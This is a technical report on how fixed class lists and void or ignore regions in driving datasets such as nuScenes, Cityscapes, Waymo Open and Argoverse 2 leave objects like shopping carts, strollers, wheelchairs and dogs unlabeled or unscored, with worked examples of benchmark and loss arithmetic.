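# Fixed class lists in driving datasets and the hazards they leave unlabeled

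## What a class list is and how a driving system uses it

Automated vehicles, and many cars that only assist a driver, locate the objects around them with software trained on labeled recordings of traffic. Human annotators give each object in the recordings a type, such as car, pedestrian or cyclist, from a fixed list called the class list, or taxonomy. This list limits what annotators can label and, in most systems, what the trained software can output.

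None of the datasets discussed below has a class for a person pushing a shopping cart. An annotator could label the person as a pedestrian and skip the cart, label the two separately, or draw one box around both, and software trained on the labels would learn something different in each case. *Pedestrians With Objects*, a patent application, describes a system that could close this gap by detecting a pedestrian and a stroller, suitcase or cart as two objects and then linking them as one "compound object".

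Five of those datasets come up throughout this report. KITTI (2012) holds an hour and a half of driving in Karlsruhe, Germany, and was the first large dataset to combine several sensors with 3D labels, according to *nuScenes Revisited* (Fong, Liong and colleagues, 2025). *The Cityscapes Dataset for Semantic Urban Scene Understanding* (Cordts, Enzweiler and colleagues, 2016) presents 5,000 finely labeled and 20,000 coarsely labeled camera images from 50 cities, most of them German. *nuScenes* (Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues, 2019) presents 1,000 scenes of 20 seconds each from Boston and Singapore, with data from cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. *Scalability in Perception for Autonomous Driving* (Sun, Kretzschmar and colleagues, 2019) introduces Waymo Open, 1,150 scenes of the same length that the robotaxi company Waymo recorded in and around San Francisco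 and Phoenix. Argoverse 2 (*Argoverse 2*, 2023) covers both perception and motion forecasting. The forecasting part alone has 250,000 scenarios of 11 seconds, according to *Trajectory Mamba* (2025), a paper on a forecasting model.

### Boxes, pixels and points

Annotators label these recordings in three ways. For 3D boxes, they fit an upright box around each object. A box in Waymo Open consists of seven numbers (three for the center, three for the size, one for the heading), and annotators add a class and an identification number that stays with the object from frame to frame. For pixel labels, they outline regions of a camera image so that every pixel gets one class, which took the Cityscapes team more than an hour and a half per image, including quality control. For lidar point labels, they assign a class to every laser return. The nuScenes data contains 1.1 billion such points. Fong and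 colleagues report that the team copied classes from the existing boxes onto the points inside them, then corrected by hand the points that a box had wrongly included, such as the ground around a wheel.

Box labels and pixel labels treat an object with no class differently. A box exists only if somebody draws it, so a box dataset can contain no record of the cart. Somebody labeling pixels has to give the cart's pixels a label, even if it is only void, the label for whatever belongs to no scored class. Cityscapes has a void label named "dynamic" for movable things such as trash bins, buggies and luggage. When Waymo (2022) announced point labels for its own dataset, it wrote that boxes alone can leave out important information.

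A single dataset can have several class lists. Waymo's has four classes for boxes in lidar data (vehicles, pedestrians, cyclists and signs), 23 for lidar points and 28 for camera pixels. Waymo's *Perception* page lists only three for boxes in camera images, leaving out signs. One of the 28 pixel classes is "Pedestrian Object", which would presumably include a shopping cart, but none of the box classes would.

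### From sensor to steering

In a working system, cameras supply images and lidar supplies a cloud of points. The nuScenes cars carried six cameras running at 12 frames a second, one lidar turning 20 times a second, and five radars. A neural network called a detector takes in this data, proposes places where an object might be, and computes one score per class for each proposal. The baseline detector that Cordts and colleagues ran on Cityscapes worked this way. A fixed procedure then discarded its low-scoring proposals and deleted overlapping duplicates.

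The detector discards scores below a cutoff called the confidence threshold. If the person's pedestrian score clears it and none of the cart's scores does, the detector reports a pedestrian and treats the cart's location as background, meaning no object, just as it would bare asphalt. Training often encourages this, because objects that annotators left unlabeled usually serve as examples of background. Engineers can lower the threshold to recover some missed objects, but the detector will then also report more objects that are not there.

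A tracker links detections over time into one object with a position, an identity and a class. Fong and colleagues define tracking, like detection, over "predefined classes", so the same class list applies. In the human labels, each track keeps one class throughout, which the nuScenes team checked by hand. A detector scores each frame separately, so the class it assigns to an object can change from frame to frame.

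A tracker's performance depends heavily on the detections it receives. Caesar and colleagues ran one tracking method on the output of three detectors. On their main tracking metric, it scored 17.9% with the strongest detector and 4.5% and 3.5% with the other two. They also added a measure of the longest gap in a track, reasoning that many short interruptions may be more acceptable than losing an object for several seconds.

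Next, a prediction module estimates where each tracked object will be a few seconds later, and the estimate depends partly on the object's class. In nuScenes, a moving car averages 6.6 meters per second, a moving bicycle 4 and a moving pedestrian 1.3. A predictor that used only these averages would place a bicycle 12 meters away after three seconds and a pedestrian about 4. Real predictors also use the object's path so far, so its class affects the estimate less. The forecasting data in Argoverse 2, for instance, provides five seconds of observed movement for predicting the next six, and sorts objects into ten classes.

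Waymo's dataset for motion prediction is shorter still on classes: vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists. Waymo did not have people draw the boxes in it. A model trained on the perception dataset generated them, so a type of object that the perception boxes lack has no ordinary route into the prediction data. (py123d's *Waymo Open Dataset* page, the documentation of a data-conversion library, does show spare codes for "unset" and "other".)

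The planner then chooses the car's own path and speed. It might leave more room around a pedestrian than around a traffic cone, or wait behind a cyclist where it would steer around a parked car. Anything the detector treats as background never reaches the planner, unless the system separately checks for obstacles without a class.

Since 2020 the nuScenes benchmark has included a measure of how detection errors affect planning, the planning KL-divergence (PKL). It compares the plan a planner makes from a detector's output with the plan it makes from human labels, and zero is a perfect score. Unlike a count of missed boxes, PKL weighs errors by their effect on driving. But the human labels are still the reference, so if annotators skipped the cart and the detector misses it too, neither plan allows for it and PKL doesn't penalize the miss.

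### How benchmarks score a detector

Recall is the share of real objects that the detector reports. Precision is the share of its reports that are correct. A lower confidence threshold generally buys recall at the price of precision, and average precision (AP) condenses the whole trade-off for one class into a number from 0 to 100%. The evaluator sweeps the threshold from high to low, computes precision p and recall r at each setting, and takes the area under the curve. Sun and colleagues write it as

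AP = 100 × ∫₀¹ max{ p(r′) : r′ ≥ r } dr

where the maximum gives each recall level the best precision available at that recall or any higher one, so that small dips in the curve do not count.

All of this presupposes a rule for when a report matches a real object. For vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists, Waymo Open requires the two boxes to overlap sufficiently. nuScenes requires the two centers to lie close together on the ground, and repeats the calculation with limits of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 meters. The mean average precision (mAP) is then the mean over the set of classes C and the set of distances D:

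mAP = (1 / (|C| × |D|)) × Σ AP(c, d), summed over every class c in C and every distance d in D

With ten classes and four distances, mAP is the mean of 40 numbers, and each class has equal weight however many objects it contains. PointPillars, a lidar detector that Caesar and colleagues trained as a baseline, reached an AP of 68.4% on cars, 59.7% on pedestrians, 4.1% on construction vehicles and 1.1% on bicycles. Its mAP of 30.5% doesn't show how poorly it detected bicycles.

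The sum includes only classes in C, so a detector earns no credit for finding a cart. If the benchmark had scored pushable objects such as carts as an eleventh class, PointPillars would have scored zero on that class because it has no output for it, and its mAP would have fallen to 27.7%.

KITTI has a separate leaderboard for each class and difficulty level, with no overall score. Fong and colleagues observe that most papers compare results only on cars of medium difficulty, which narrows the list further in practice.

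Newer research models learn several steps of the pipeline together but still use a fixed class list. *OmniScene* (2025) presents one such model and reports detection, tracking and prediction results on nuScenes. The model's detection mAP is 41.8%, the same as that of an earlier model, SparseDrive.

### Four places where someone sets the list

The annotation manual, the benchmark's rules, the network's outputs and the planner's class-specific rules each use a fixed list of classes, and these lists may differ.

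The manual comes first in time. For nuScenes it gave annotators 23 classes, and one of them, pushable_pullable, is by its name the obvious home for a shopping cart. Caesar and colleagues then merged similar classes and dropped others to arrive at ten for the detection benchmark, and left three of those out of the tracking benchmark because such objects mostly stand still. Some of the results:

| Class in the annotations | Class in the detection benchmark | Class in the tracking benchmark |
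| --- | --- | --- |
| adult | pedestrian | pedestrian |
| police_officer | pedestrian | pedestrian |
| construction (vehicle) | construction_vehicle | void |
| trafficcone | traffic_cone | void |
| stroller | void | void |
| pushable_pullable | void | void |
| debris | void | void |

So even if an annotator labels the cart in every frame, the benchmark leaves it out, while the person behind it counts in both tasks. Rarity does not explain the omission, since the *data card nuScenes*, an online tally of the labels, lists 24,605 boxes for pushable and pullable objects (against 208,240 for adults), well above Caesar and colleagues' minimum of 10,000.

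Whoever builds a network chooses its outputs, but researchers mostly copy the benchmark's list because only the classes on it are scored. Dilation10, the best baseline that Cordts and colleagues evaluated, has 19 feature maps in the layers of its final module, one for each class that Cityscapes scores and none for void. A detector can output background for the cart, but a pixel-labeling network like Dilation10 has to assign each of the cart's pixels to one of its 19 classes, such as road, person or car.

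Engineers also decide how the planner treats each class, and they can regroup the classes again at this stage. Companies publish little about these rules, and much of what outsiders know comes from crash investigations. Academic planning tests do not supply the missing information. Fong and colleagues recount that, on the planning test researchers commonly run on nuScenes recordings, a method that used only the car's own past and present motion outperformed methods that used cameras, lidar or maps. A good score on such a test is therefore weak evidence that a planner responds properly to anything the detector finds.

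Five kinds of evidence help show how class lists affect the way driving systems handle real hazards. Annotation manuals show what annotators were told to mark, but not how faithfully they did so. Analysis of a detector's design can establish which errors are possible and under what conditions, but not how often they occur. Controlled experiments can measure how error rates change when researchers add or withhold a class, though the recordings they use may be easier than real driving. Crash investigations and recalls can prove that a deployed system failed in a particular way in traffic, but they are few and don't give a failure rate. Studies of engineering practice describe how companies choose, change and test their lists, but rely mostly on the companies' own accounts.

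## What the annotation manuals include and exclude

The people who record a driving dataset usually also write its annotation manual. A team at nuTonomy, the robotaxi company now called Motional, did both for nuScenes. Researchers at the carmaker Daimler and three German research institutions did both for Cityscapes, as did Waymo for Waymo Open. Argo AI, a self-driving company that closed in 2022, worked with several universities on Argoverse 2. University researchers created KITTI. Each team had to decide which classes to annotate, which objects belong in each, and which classes its benchmark would score.

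### How the teams chose their classes

nuScenes has the clearest published rule. From their 23 annotated classes, Caesar and colleagues merged similar ones and removed any with fewer than 10,000 boxes, with this result:

| Result in the detection benchmark | Annotated classes, with number of boxes where it matters |
| --- | --- |
| pedestrian | adult (208,240), construction worker (9,161), child (2,066), police officer (727) |
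| bus | rigid bus (14,501), bendy bus (1,820) |
| kept as they were | car, truck, trailer, construction vehicle, motorcycle, bicycle, barrier, traffic cone |
| void | pushable or pullable object (24,605), debris (3,016), bicycle rack (2,713), stroller (1,072), animal (787), police vehicle (638), wheelchair (503), personal mobility (395), ambulance (49) |

The counts come from the online data card *NuScenes Dataset*. The card is inconsistent in places: it lists 503 wheelchair boxes next to a remark that wheelchair use is "not explicitly categorized". But its ranking agrees with that of Caesar and colleagues, who found that cars and adults were the most frequent categories and ambulances the least.

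Whether a small class was kept depended on whether somebody judged it similar to a large one. Construction workers, children, police officers, wheelchairs, strollers and personal mobility (judging by its name, the class for scooters and similar devices) each have fewer than 10,000 boxes. The benchmark mapping counts the first three as pedestrians and makes the other three void. In the full label names that py123d reproduces, all six have the same prefix as adults, human.pedestrian, so the annotators' naming scheme groups wheelchair users with pedestrians even though the benchmark mapping does not. Merging the three void classes into pedestrian would have added 1,970 boxes to 220,194, an increase of less than 1%. The mapping also treats vehicles unevenly, merging bendy buses with other buses but not police vehicles with cars.

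A team could reasonably label wheelchairs and strollers separately from people on foot, because their shapes differ and training on the mixture might give a detector a less precise representation of pedestrians. But toddlers also look quite different from adults, and Caesar and colleagues do not discuss how different two things must look to be labeled separately.

Pushable and pullable objects, as the previous section noted, had more than enough boxes to stay, and no other class that became void did. They account for 73% of all the boxes that became void, while bicycles stayed in with fewer than half as many boxes (11,859). Caesar and colleagues list the class as void without giving a reason. It is unlikely to have been dropped because the objects mostly stand still, since barriers and traffic cones do too and are missing only from the tracking benchmark. The class's mix of shapes and sizes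 is also an unlikely reason, since construction vehicles stayed in even though Fong and colleagues found them the most irregular in size. The team may have worked from an earlier count, but that count would have to show fewer than 10,000 pushable objects and still more than 10,000 bicycles.

Merging classes also removes distinctions that annotators recorded. The mapping labels both a police officer directing traffic and a child at the curb as pedestrians, so a detector trained on the ten classes cannot distinguish them in its output.

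Looking back in 2025, Fong and colleagues count nuScenes's broad list of 23 classes as a strength because it lets users concentrate on rare classes. They criticize KITTI's leaderboard for drawing researchers away from rare classes, but the same criticism applies to nuScenes, where work on wheelchairs or strollers earns no credit. The benchmark for lidar points similarly reduces up to 32 annotated classes to 16, ten for objects and six for surroundings such as road and vegetation.

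Cityscapes has 30 annotated classes, but its benchmark scores only 19. According to the paper that introduced the dataset, the team chose the 30 by considering how often a class occurs, how relevant it is to the application, how much effort it takes to annotate, and whether it fits with earlier datasets. The team then left the rarest classes out of the benchmark. Some of these considerations show in the definitions that Cordts and colleagues gave their annotators, which describe guard rails as rare in inner cities and include a "pole group" class for poles that are cumbersome to label one by one. Neither class counts toward the scores, and the Cityscapes website lists nine more that evaluation treats as void, including caravans, trailers, parking areas and the fallback classes "ground", "dynamic" and "static".

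Some class boundaries have odd results. The benchmark scores a trailer behind a truck because it belongs to the truck class, but not a trailer behind a car, because that belongs to the unscored trailer class.

Cityscapes divides people into two classes by how they get around. The class "person" covers all humans who would "primarily rely on their legs to move if necessary", including babies, people sitting down and somebody pushing a bicycle. A "rider" relies on a device to move, such as a bicycle, skateboard, horse, wheelchair, road-cleaning vehicle or convertible. The driver of a closed car is neither, because annotators label whatever shows through a car's windows as part of the car.

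KITTI's label files distinguish eight types of object: car, van, truck, pedestrian, seated person, cyclist, tram and miscellaneous. Most papers use three. Li, Yu and colleagues (2022) write in *Delving into the Pre-training Paradigm of Monocular 3D Object Detection* that KITTI has "mainly three classes of targets needing to be considered", namely cars, pedestrians and cyclists. *Argoverse 2*, in a comparison of datasets, lists KITTI as having three classes, so the other five types are missing from the description of the dataset as well as from the scores.

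Waymo gives no reason for limiting its boxes to four classes. Its annotators also labeled the pixels of 100,000 camera images, using more classes, such as ground animals, birds and "dynamic". Waymo defines pedestrians with eleven rules, which *Guideline-Consistent Segmentation via Multi-Agent Refinement* (Vats, Rathee and Davis, 2025) reprints. People on kick scooters, Segways and skateboards count as pedestrians, and one box covers both the person and the device. Annotators do not label mannequins, statues, posters, reflections or people inside vehicles, but they do label people standing on a flatbed or on top of a car or truck.

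Under the same rules, a pedestrian's box includes a small child in arms or a carried item shorter than two meters, such as an umbrella or a handbag. It excludes longer items and any bicycle or shopping cart the person is pushing. In this dataset, annotators who follow the rules therefore draw a box around the person but not around the shopping cart from the previous section, because no box class covers the cart.

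*Argoverse 2* says that existing datasets offer no way to measure how well a system forecasts buses and motorcycles, or detects strollers and wheelchairs. The first version, *Argoverse* (2019), had the same problem. It defines 15 classes, including strollers and animals (four-legged ones, "primarily dogs or cats"), but its benchmark scored only three. *Argoverse 2* lengthens the list to 30 classes and scores the 26 that have at least 6,000 boxes, including wheelchair, stroller, dog and "wheeled device", the class for electric scooters.

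The Argoverse 2 threshold of 6,000 boxes is much lower than the 10,000 of nuScenes when measured as time in view, because Argoverse 2 has boxes ten times a second and nuScenes twice a second. The 6,000 boxes come to 10 minutes and the 10,000 to 83 minutes. With a 10-minute threshold, nuScenes would have kept debris (25 minutes) and bicycle racks (23), but still dropped strollers (9) and wheelchairs (about 4).

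The Argoverse team also chose its scenes by hand, looking for crowded streets and under-represented objects, partly so that rare classes would have enough examples. A class list may therefore not reflect what is typical on the road. In nuScenes, by contrast, the recordings determined which classes stayed in the list.

Argoverse 2 uses its long class list only for detection. Its forecasting part scores five types of moving road user: vehicles, pedestrians, buses, cyclists and motorcyclists. *Argoverse 2* mentions scooters and pets as examples of road users whose movement a car must predict, but pets fit none of the five types.

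### Six cases compared

The table below shows the differences for particular objects. The nuScenes entries are based on the class names, and the Waymo column covers only 3D boxes. Two of the Argoverse entries use the 2019 definitions.

| Case | nuScenes | Cityscapes | Waymo Open | Argoverse 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wheelchair user | wheelchair (void) | rider | pedestrian, presumably | wheelchair |
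| Child in a stroller | stroller (void) | child: person; stroller: dynamic (void) | child: pedestrian; stroller: no box | stroller |
| E-scooter rider | personal mobility (void) | rider | pedestrian, in one box with the scooter | wheeled device, for the scooter |
| Person pushing a bicycle | pedestrian and bicycle | person and bicycle | person: pedestrian; bicycle: no box | pedestrian and bicycle (2019) |
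| Dog | animal (void) | dynamic (void) | no box | dog |
| Loose trash bin | pushable or debris (both void) | dynamic (void) | no box | other mover (2019) |

KITTI's three usual classes have a place for the person pushing the bicycle and none for the dog or the bin.

Wheelchair users are labeled differently in each of the four columns. A model trained on Cityscapes learns to put them in the same class as motorcyclists. That label covers only the person. The chair fits none of the vehicle classes, so by the definitions its pixels go to "dynamic", which the benchmark does not score. A model trained on Waymo's boxes probably learns to put wheelchair users with people on foot, though none of the eleven pedestrian rules mentions wheelchairs, so annotators had to decide for themselves. A model trained on the ten nuScenes classes gets no labeled examples of wheelchairs.

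Waymo Open labels e-scooter riders as pedestrians, while Cityscapes labels them as riders. The pedestrian class suits a detector, because from a distance somebody standing on a scooter looks a lot like somebody standing on the pavement. The rider class suits a predictor better, because an e-scooter goes several times as fast as a person walks. Waymo's pedestrian class therefore covers a wide range of speeds, so a prediction module has to get an object's speed from its movement.

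Waymo's rules call for separate boxes around a child in a stroller and the person pushing it. The child's box does not include the stroller, so an empty stroller has no box. When somebody pushes a stroller off the curb, its front wheels enter the lane before any person does, and no box in Waymo Open covers the wheels. In nuScenes the stroller has a box, but the benchmark does not count it.

All four datasets label a person pushing a bicycle as a pedestrian, or "person" in Cityscapes, but they differ on the bicycle. It has its own class in three of them and gets no box in Waymo Open. Anyone who combines the datasets needs a rule for handling the bicycle.

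Dogs and trash bins are covered worst. Cityscapes labels both as "dynamic". nuScenes gives them separate labels, but its benchmark discards both. Only Argoverse 2 includes dogs in its scoring. A trash bin could fall under "other mover", the 2019 Argoverse class for movable objects on the road that fit no other category, but that class was not one of the three in the benchmark.

### Objects left out because of where they are

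Annotators also skip some objects whose types are on the list. In Argoverse 2 they label an object only if it is within five meters of the mapped drivable area, so a dog on a lawn six meters from the road has no box, although "dog" is a class. The nuScenes team removed boxes that contained no lidar or radar points, reasoning that those objects were probably hidden or far away. Waymo's annotators leave a possible pedestrian unlabeled if they can't tell from the camera image whether it is one, and the dataset has "no label zones" for areas such as the far side of a highway. Cityscapes annotators use the label "static" for anything they can't make out because it is too far away or blocked from view.

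Each rule is sensible for a team that pays for labels and wants them to be correct. Together, the rules tend to exclude objects that people find hard to recognize, and many of those are probably hard for a detector too. If so, detectors will score somewhat higher on these datasets than they would if every object in the same streets were counted.

### Labels that depart from the guidelines

Vats and colleagues report that pixel labels in Waymo Open often violate Waymo's own guidelines. They compare two images taken a short time apart in the same scene. In the first, the pedestrian masks (the pixels annotators assigned to each person) follow the rule about including small carried items, but in the second they don't.

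One study tested a method that gets general-purpose AI models to follow long labeling instructions. It needed reference labels that followed those instructions, so it did not use Waymo's. The test used 101 images from 55 scenes, drawn from a pool of 130 that fully complied with the pedestrian rules.

The paper doesn't report a rate. It bases "often" on what was seen while picking images, and it doesn't give the number examined to find 130 good ones. It also covers only pedestrians.

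The guidelines that Vats and colleagues reprint may not have applied to the labels they checked. The guidelines mention bounding boxes and seem to have been written for them, but the labels were pixel labels. Only the pixel list has a "Pedestrian Object" class. If the people labeling pixels were told to put umbrellas and bags in that class, a mask without the umbrella would be correct, and it would look like a violation only under the wrong manual. Even if the count of violations is wrong for this reason, the finding of inconsistency holds, because two frames of the same scene that treat carried items differently can't both be right under any one rule.

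The experiment also gives some idea of how hard such rules are to apply. Vats and colleagues measured how far a model's pedestrian masks overlapped with their corrected ones. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 67.8% when its only instruction was the word "Pedestrian" and 69.0% with Waymo's full rules. Grounded SAM, a system that segments whatever a short text prompt names, fell from 75.0% to 20.4% when given the full rules, which were far longer than the prompts it was built for. The team's own method, in which one model checks another's masks against the relevant rules and sends back corrections, reached 80.6%. Some of the remaining gap comes from imprecise outlines rather than the rules. Still, replacing human annotators with a model would not by itself make labels follow the manual.

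Inconsistent labels can spread from one dataset to another. As the previous section described, Waymo used a model trained on its perception labels to draw the boxes in its motion prediction data. If annotators labeled some kind of object inconsistently, the model may have learned to do the same. Comparing the motion prediction data with the manual wouldn't reveal the error, because no annotator used the manual to label that data.

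The published evidence on nuScenes label quality is the team's own description. Scale AI, a data-labeling company, annotated the dataset, with several rounds of quality checks that Fong and colleagues call undocumented. They add that this is normal, since most teams buy their labels from outside companies that do not disclose their procedures. The nuScenes team also checked each track's class by hand and made a video of each scene with the boxes drawn in, because annotators easily lose the overview in an interactive 3D viewer. The team found several objects without boxes this way. Fong and colleagues describe the final labels as highly accurate but give no error rate. The checks make it likely that class errors within the 23 classes are rare, but they give no evidence about objects that fit none of those classes well, where two careful annotators could choose differently and both be following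 the instructions.

Publishing the instructions at least lets outsiders see where that could happen. *Mixed Signals* (2025), which presents a dataset recorded from several vehicles, prints its full annotator instructions, with a definition for each category. The 2019 Argoverse definitions are also public, and some are ambiguous. They define a pedestrian as a person "not driving or riding in/on a vehicle". This includes somebody pushing a bicycle, but whether it includes somebody in a wheelchair depends on whether the team considered a wheelchair a vehicle.

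### What companies use in their own cars

All of these lists come from datasets that companies and universities released for research. The lists used in vehicles on the road are mostly secret, but the little that companies have published suggests that they are longer. Waymo (2019) wrote that its vehicles scan for road workers, animals and obstructions as well as pedestrians, cyclists and vehicles. The box labels in Waymo Open, released the same year, have no class for animals or obstructions, and road workers are labeled as pedestrians. In *Beyond the bike lane* (2021), Waymo wrote that its system needs to recognize tandems, recumbent bikes, tricycles and velomobiles (pedal vehicles with an enclosed body). The public list has one class, cyclist, for all of them.

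These blog posts are for a general audience and don't explain how the system "recognizes" a velomobile. It might have a velomobile class, or a single cyclist class with enough velomobiles in the training data, or it might just detect that something is there and avoid it. The posts don't include error rates either. They do show that a gap in Waymo Open doesn't imply the same gap in Waymo's cars. The manuals are better evidence about academic detectors, which researchers train directly on these labels. Assessing a deployed car requires evidence from the car itself.

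## Void, ignore and don't-care regions

Driving recordings contain objects that annotation manuals assign to void, as well as areas that nobody labeled. Training and scoring a model require a rule for both. The usual rule is to exclude them, so that the model's output there doesn't count for or against it. Researchers call such an area an ignore region.

### Reasons for leaving an area out

Annotators skip areas for largely unrelated reasons. An object may be too far away, or they may be unable to identify it. Labeling each item may take more effort than it is worth, as with the bicycles in a packed rack. The area may show the recording car itself, or annotators may recognize an object but have no scored class for it. Cityscapes has labels for all of these situations. The table lists them alongside rules from other datasets, including *CityPersons* (Zhang, Benenson and Schiele, 2017), which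 added pedestrian boxes to the Cityscapes images.

| Reason | Cityscapes labels | Elsewhere |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Not identifiable | static, ground | CityPersons: places where a person may or may not be present |
| Too far away | static | KITTI: DontCare areas |
| Too costly to label | pole group | nuScenes: bicycle racks; probably Waymo's No Label Zones |
| Artifact of the recording | ego vehicle, rectification border, out of roi (a 5-pixel strip at the image edge) | |
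| Identified, but off the scored list | dynamic, trailer, caravan, bridge, tunnel and others | CityPersons: seated people |

Training code usually erases these distinctions. DagsHub's *cityscapes.py*, a script for loading the dataset, gives 15 labels the same training number, 255, and marks them all as ignored in evaluation. These labels cover the hood of the recording car, mountains, bridges and a trash bin in the middle of the lane. Masking the hood is harmless because Cordts and colleagues supply its outline even for the test images and any carmaker knows where its own hood is, but nobody knows in advance where a trash bin will be.

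### What masking does in training

For each pixel i, a pixel-labeling network computes a raw score per class and converts the scores into probabilities p that add up to 1. Cross-entropy, the standard training loss, is −ln p of the correct class, which is near zero when the network gives that class a high probability. The masked version averages it over the labeled pixels only:

L = −(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ(yᵢ), summed over pixels i whose label yᵢ is not void

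where N is the number of those pixels. Training then changes the network's weights according to the gradient, which measures how the loss responds to each score. For a labeled pixel, the gradient is (p − 1)/N on the score of the correct class and p/N on every other score. A void pixel doesn't appear in the sum, so its gradient is zero on every score.

Take three pixels and three classes. Pixel C belongs to a trash bin.

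| Pixel | Label | Probability of road / car / person | −ln p | Gradient on the three scores |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | road | 0.80 / 0.10 / 0.10 | 0.223 | −0.10 / +0.05 / +0.05 |
| B | person | 0.30 / 0.20 / 0.50 | 0.693 | +0.15 / +0.10 / −0.25 |
| C | void | 0.90 / 0.05 / 0.05 | left out | 0 / 0 / 0 |

The loss is (0.223 + 0.693) / 2 = 0.458. Gradient descent raises the road score at A and the person score at B. At C, the network assigns a 90% probability to road, although the object is a trash bin. Training doesn't correct this error because the loss leaves out C. The loss would still be 0.458 if the network assigned a 98% probability to person there.

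If the annotator had labeled the bin as road, N would be 3, the loss would fall to 0.341, and the bin's road score would get a gradient of −0.033, so training would make the network even more likely to classify bins as road. Masking avoids reinforcing that mistake, but it doesn't teach the network that a bin is an obstacle.

Cordts and colleagues trained their own baselines with this mask, on both the fine and the coarse labels, and write that void pixels "do not induce any gradient". The output at those pixels is unconstrained but not random. The network applies the same weights everywhere, so its output for the bin depends on which labeled things the bin resembles. *The Fishyscapes Benchmark* (Blum, Sarlin and colleagues, 2019) gives an example with an object type absent from training, in which a network confidently labels a tiger as a person. That error might still make a car brake, but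 labeling the tiger as road would not.

Something similar can happen in a box detector if the loss skips too many of its outputs. In the *TAO Toolkit Sparse4D Transfer Learning Issue Report*, posted on Nvidia's developer forum, a user describes a detector that confidently reported many objects that weren't there. The user concluded that the training code left candidate detections out of the classification loss whenever they matched no labeled object, so many of them were never trained to score low. This is one person's reading of the code, but it fits the arithmetic above.

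Engineers can also mask the input. When Caesar and colleagues trained PointPillars on nuScenes, they deleted all lidar points inside bicycle racks because annotators had not boxed the bicycles there individually. This goes further than masking the loss, since the network trains without any lidar points from inside racks but receives them on the road.

### What scoring rules leave uncounted

KITTI's label files contain a ninth type besides the eight types of object. It is called DontCare, and it marks areas where annotators left objects unlabeled, for instance because they were too far from the laser scanner. Scoring then goes roughly like this:

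1. Match the detector's reports to the labeled objects.
2. Count every labeled object without a match as a miss.
3. Discard unmatched reports that fall in a DontCare area.
4. Count the remaining unmatched reports as false.

Suppose an image has ten labeled cars and a DontCare area that contains five unlabeled cars. Three detectors each find eight of the labeled cars and report one nonexistent car outside the DontCare area. They differ only in what they report inside it.

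| Reports in the DontCare area | Precision / recall with the rule | Precision / recall without the rule | True precision / recall, all 15 cars |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Detector A: three real cars | 89% / 80% | 67% / 80% | 92% / 73% |
| Detector B: nothing | 89% / 80% | 89% / 80% | 89% / 53% |
| Detector C: three cars that don't exist | 89% / 80% | 67% / 80% | 67% / 53% |

Without the rule, A unfairly scores worse than B because it found real cars. With the rule, all three tie, even though B missed every car in the area and C reported three that weren't there.

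Waymo Open's No Label Zones are polygons fixed to the ground, and a flag on every lidar point records whether it lies in one. According to Waymo, anyone using its scoring code must mark whether each detection overlaps a zone, presumably so that the code can drop those that do instead of counting them as false positives. A car can usually safely ignore what happens in a zone such as the far side of a highway, but not a vehicle that crosses the median. A detector gets no credit for spotting that vehicle while it is still in the zone.

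Waymo's *3D Detection*, the page with the benchmark's rules, also excludes labeled boxes that contain no lidar points, regardless of location. A box with one to five points counts only at the harder of two difficulty levels. A detector can therefore miss an object that returned no laser light without lowering its score, even if the object is clearly visible in the camera image. MMDetection3D, an open-source toolkit for 3D detection, has a similar rule for training and generally treats a box as valid only if it contains at least one lidar or radar point.

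In nuScenes, annotators draw one box around a whole bicycle rack, and the metrics ignore racks, so neither missed nor falsely detected bicycles in the rack affect the score. Void classes work differently, because the benchmark removes their boxes from its labels without leaving an ignore region.

Such choices can change a score greatly. When Caesar and colleagues removed every PointPillars detection and every label that was not on a mapped road or sidewalk, the same detector's AP for bicycles rose from 1% to 30%. They think that bicycles off the map are mostly parked and partly hidden. If so, the higher score is more relevant to driving, but readers would get a very different idea of how well the detector finds bicycles depending on which score they saw.

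Pedestrian benchmarks exclude some people from scoring, as well as some image regions. Zhang and colleagues' default setting counts only pedestrians who are at least 50 pixels tall and at most 35% hidden. Detectors are not penalized for detections that match cyclists, seated people or ignore regions, or for missing a seated person. Seated people make up about 5% of the 35,016 people in the dataset, which also has 13,172 ignore regions.

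Ignore regions do not prevent every unfair false positive. *The EuroCity Persons Dataset* (2018), which presents another pedestrian benchmark, sorts a detector's false positives by what they touch. Some touch ignore regions without matching them, apparently because people inside a region trigger badly placed boxes around it.

### Masking compared with training as background

Zhang and colleagues measured how much masking ignore regions helps a detector. Ignore regions are areas where the annotator couldn't tell whether a person was present or couldn't separate the people in a group. The detector, Faster R-CNN, trains on a sample of candidate boxes from each image, and the standard code sampled ignore regions as background. The team changed the code to exclude these regions from sampling.

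They scored the detector by its miss rate, the share of pedestrians it fails to find, averaged over settings that allow between 0.01 and 1 false report per image. The miss rate fell from 12.70% to 11.37% on Caltech, an older pedestrian dataset, and from 22.54% to 21.31% on CityPersons. Better-aligned boxes then lowered the CityPersons figure to 15.14%, a drop about five times as large.

The improvement is small, but it appears on both datasets and has a plausible cause, since a blurred crowd labeled "no person here" is a bad training example. But it was measured on clearly visible pedestrians. The score leaves out the ignore regions, so the experiment can't show whether the detector got better or worse at finding people inside them.

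Masking some of these regions could even do harm. Zhang and colleagues also asked annotators to mark posters, statues, mannequins and reflections as ignore regions. "Background" would be a correct label for a mannequin, and a detector that never trains on mannequins as background gets less training in distinguishing them from people.

### Training on void as a signal for unknown objects

Void pixels can also serve as training examples of what lies outside a network's classes. Blum and colleagues tested this on DeepLab-v3+, a pixel-labeling network, trained on Cityscapes. They trained one version to spread its probabilities evenly over all classes on void pixels. A second version had void as an extra output class, and that class's score served as the anomaly score. A third, the Dirichlet version, was trained to output a distribution over possible probabilities, with a wide spread on void pixels.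 They compared these with the ordinary network, using the evenness of its probabilities as the anomaly score, and with a Bayesian version that runs the network repeatedly with parts switched off at random and measures how much the outputs disagree.

The hardest test was Lost & Found, 275 real images of small objects lying on streets and parking lots. AP measures how well the alarm separates the pixels of those objects from all other pixels. The false alarm rate is the share of normal pixels that set off the alarm when the threshold is set to catch 95% of the object pixels. Mean IoU measures how accurately the network still labels the ordinary Cityscapes classes.

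| Version | Trains on void | AP | False alarm rate | Mean IoU |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary network | no | 2.9% | 44.8% | 80.3% |
| Even probabilities on void | yes | 1.7% | 30.6% | 79.0% |
| Void as an extra class | yes | 10.3% | 22.1% | 70.4% |
| Dirichlet | yes | 34.3% | 47.4% | 70.5% |
| Bayesian | no | 9.8% | 38.5% | 73.8% |

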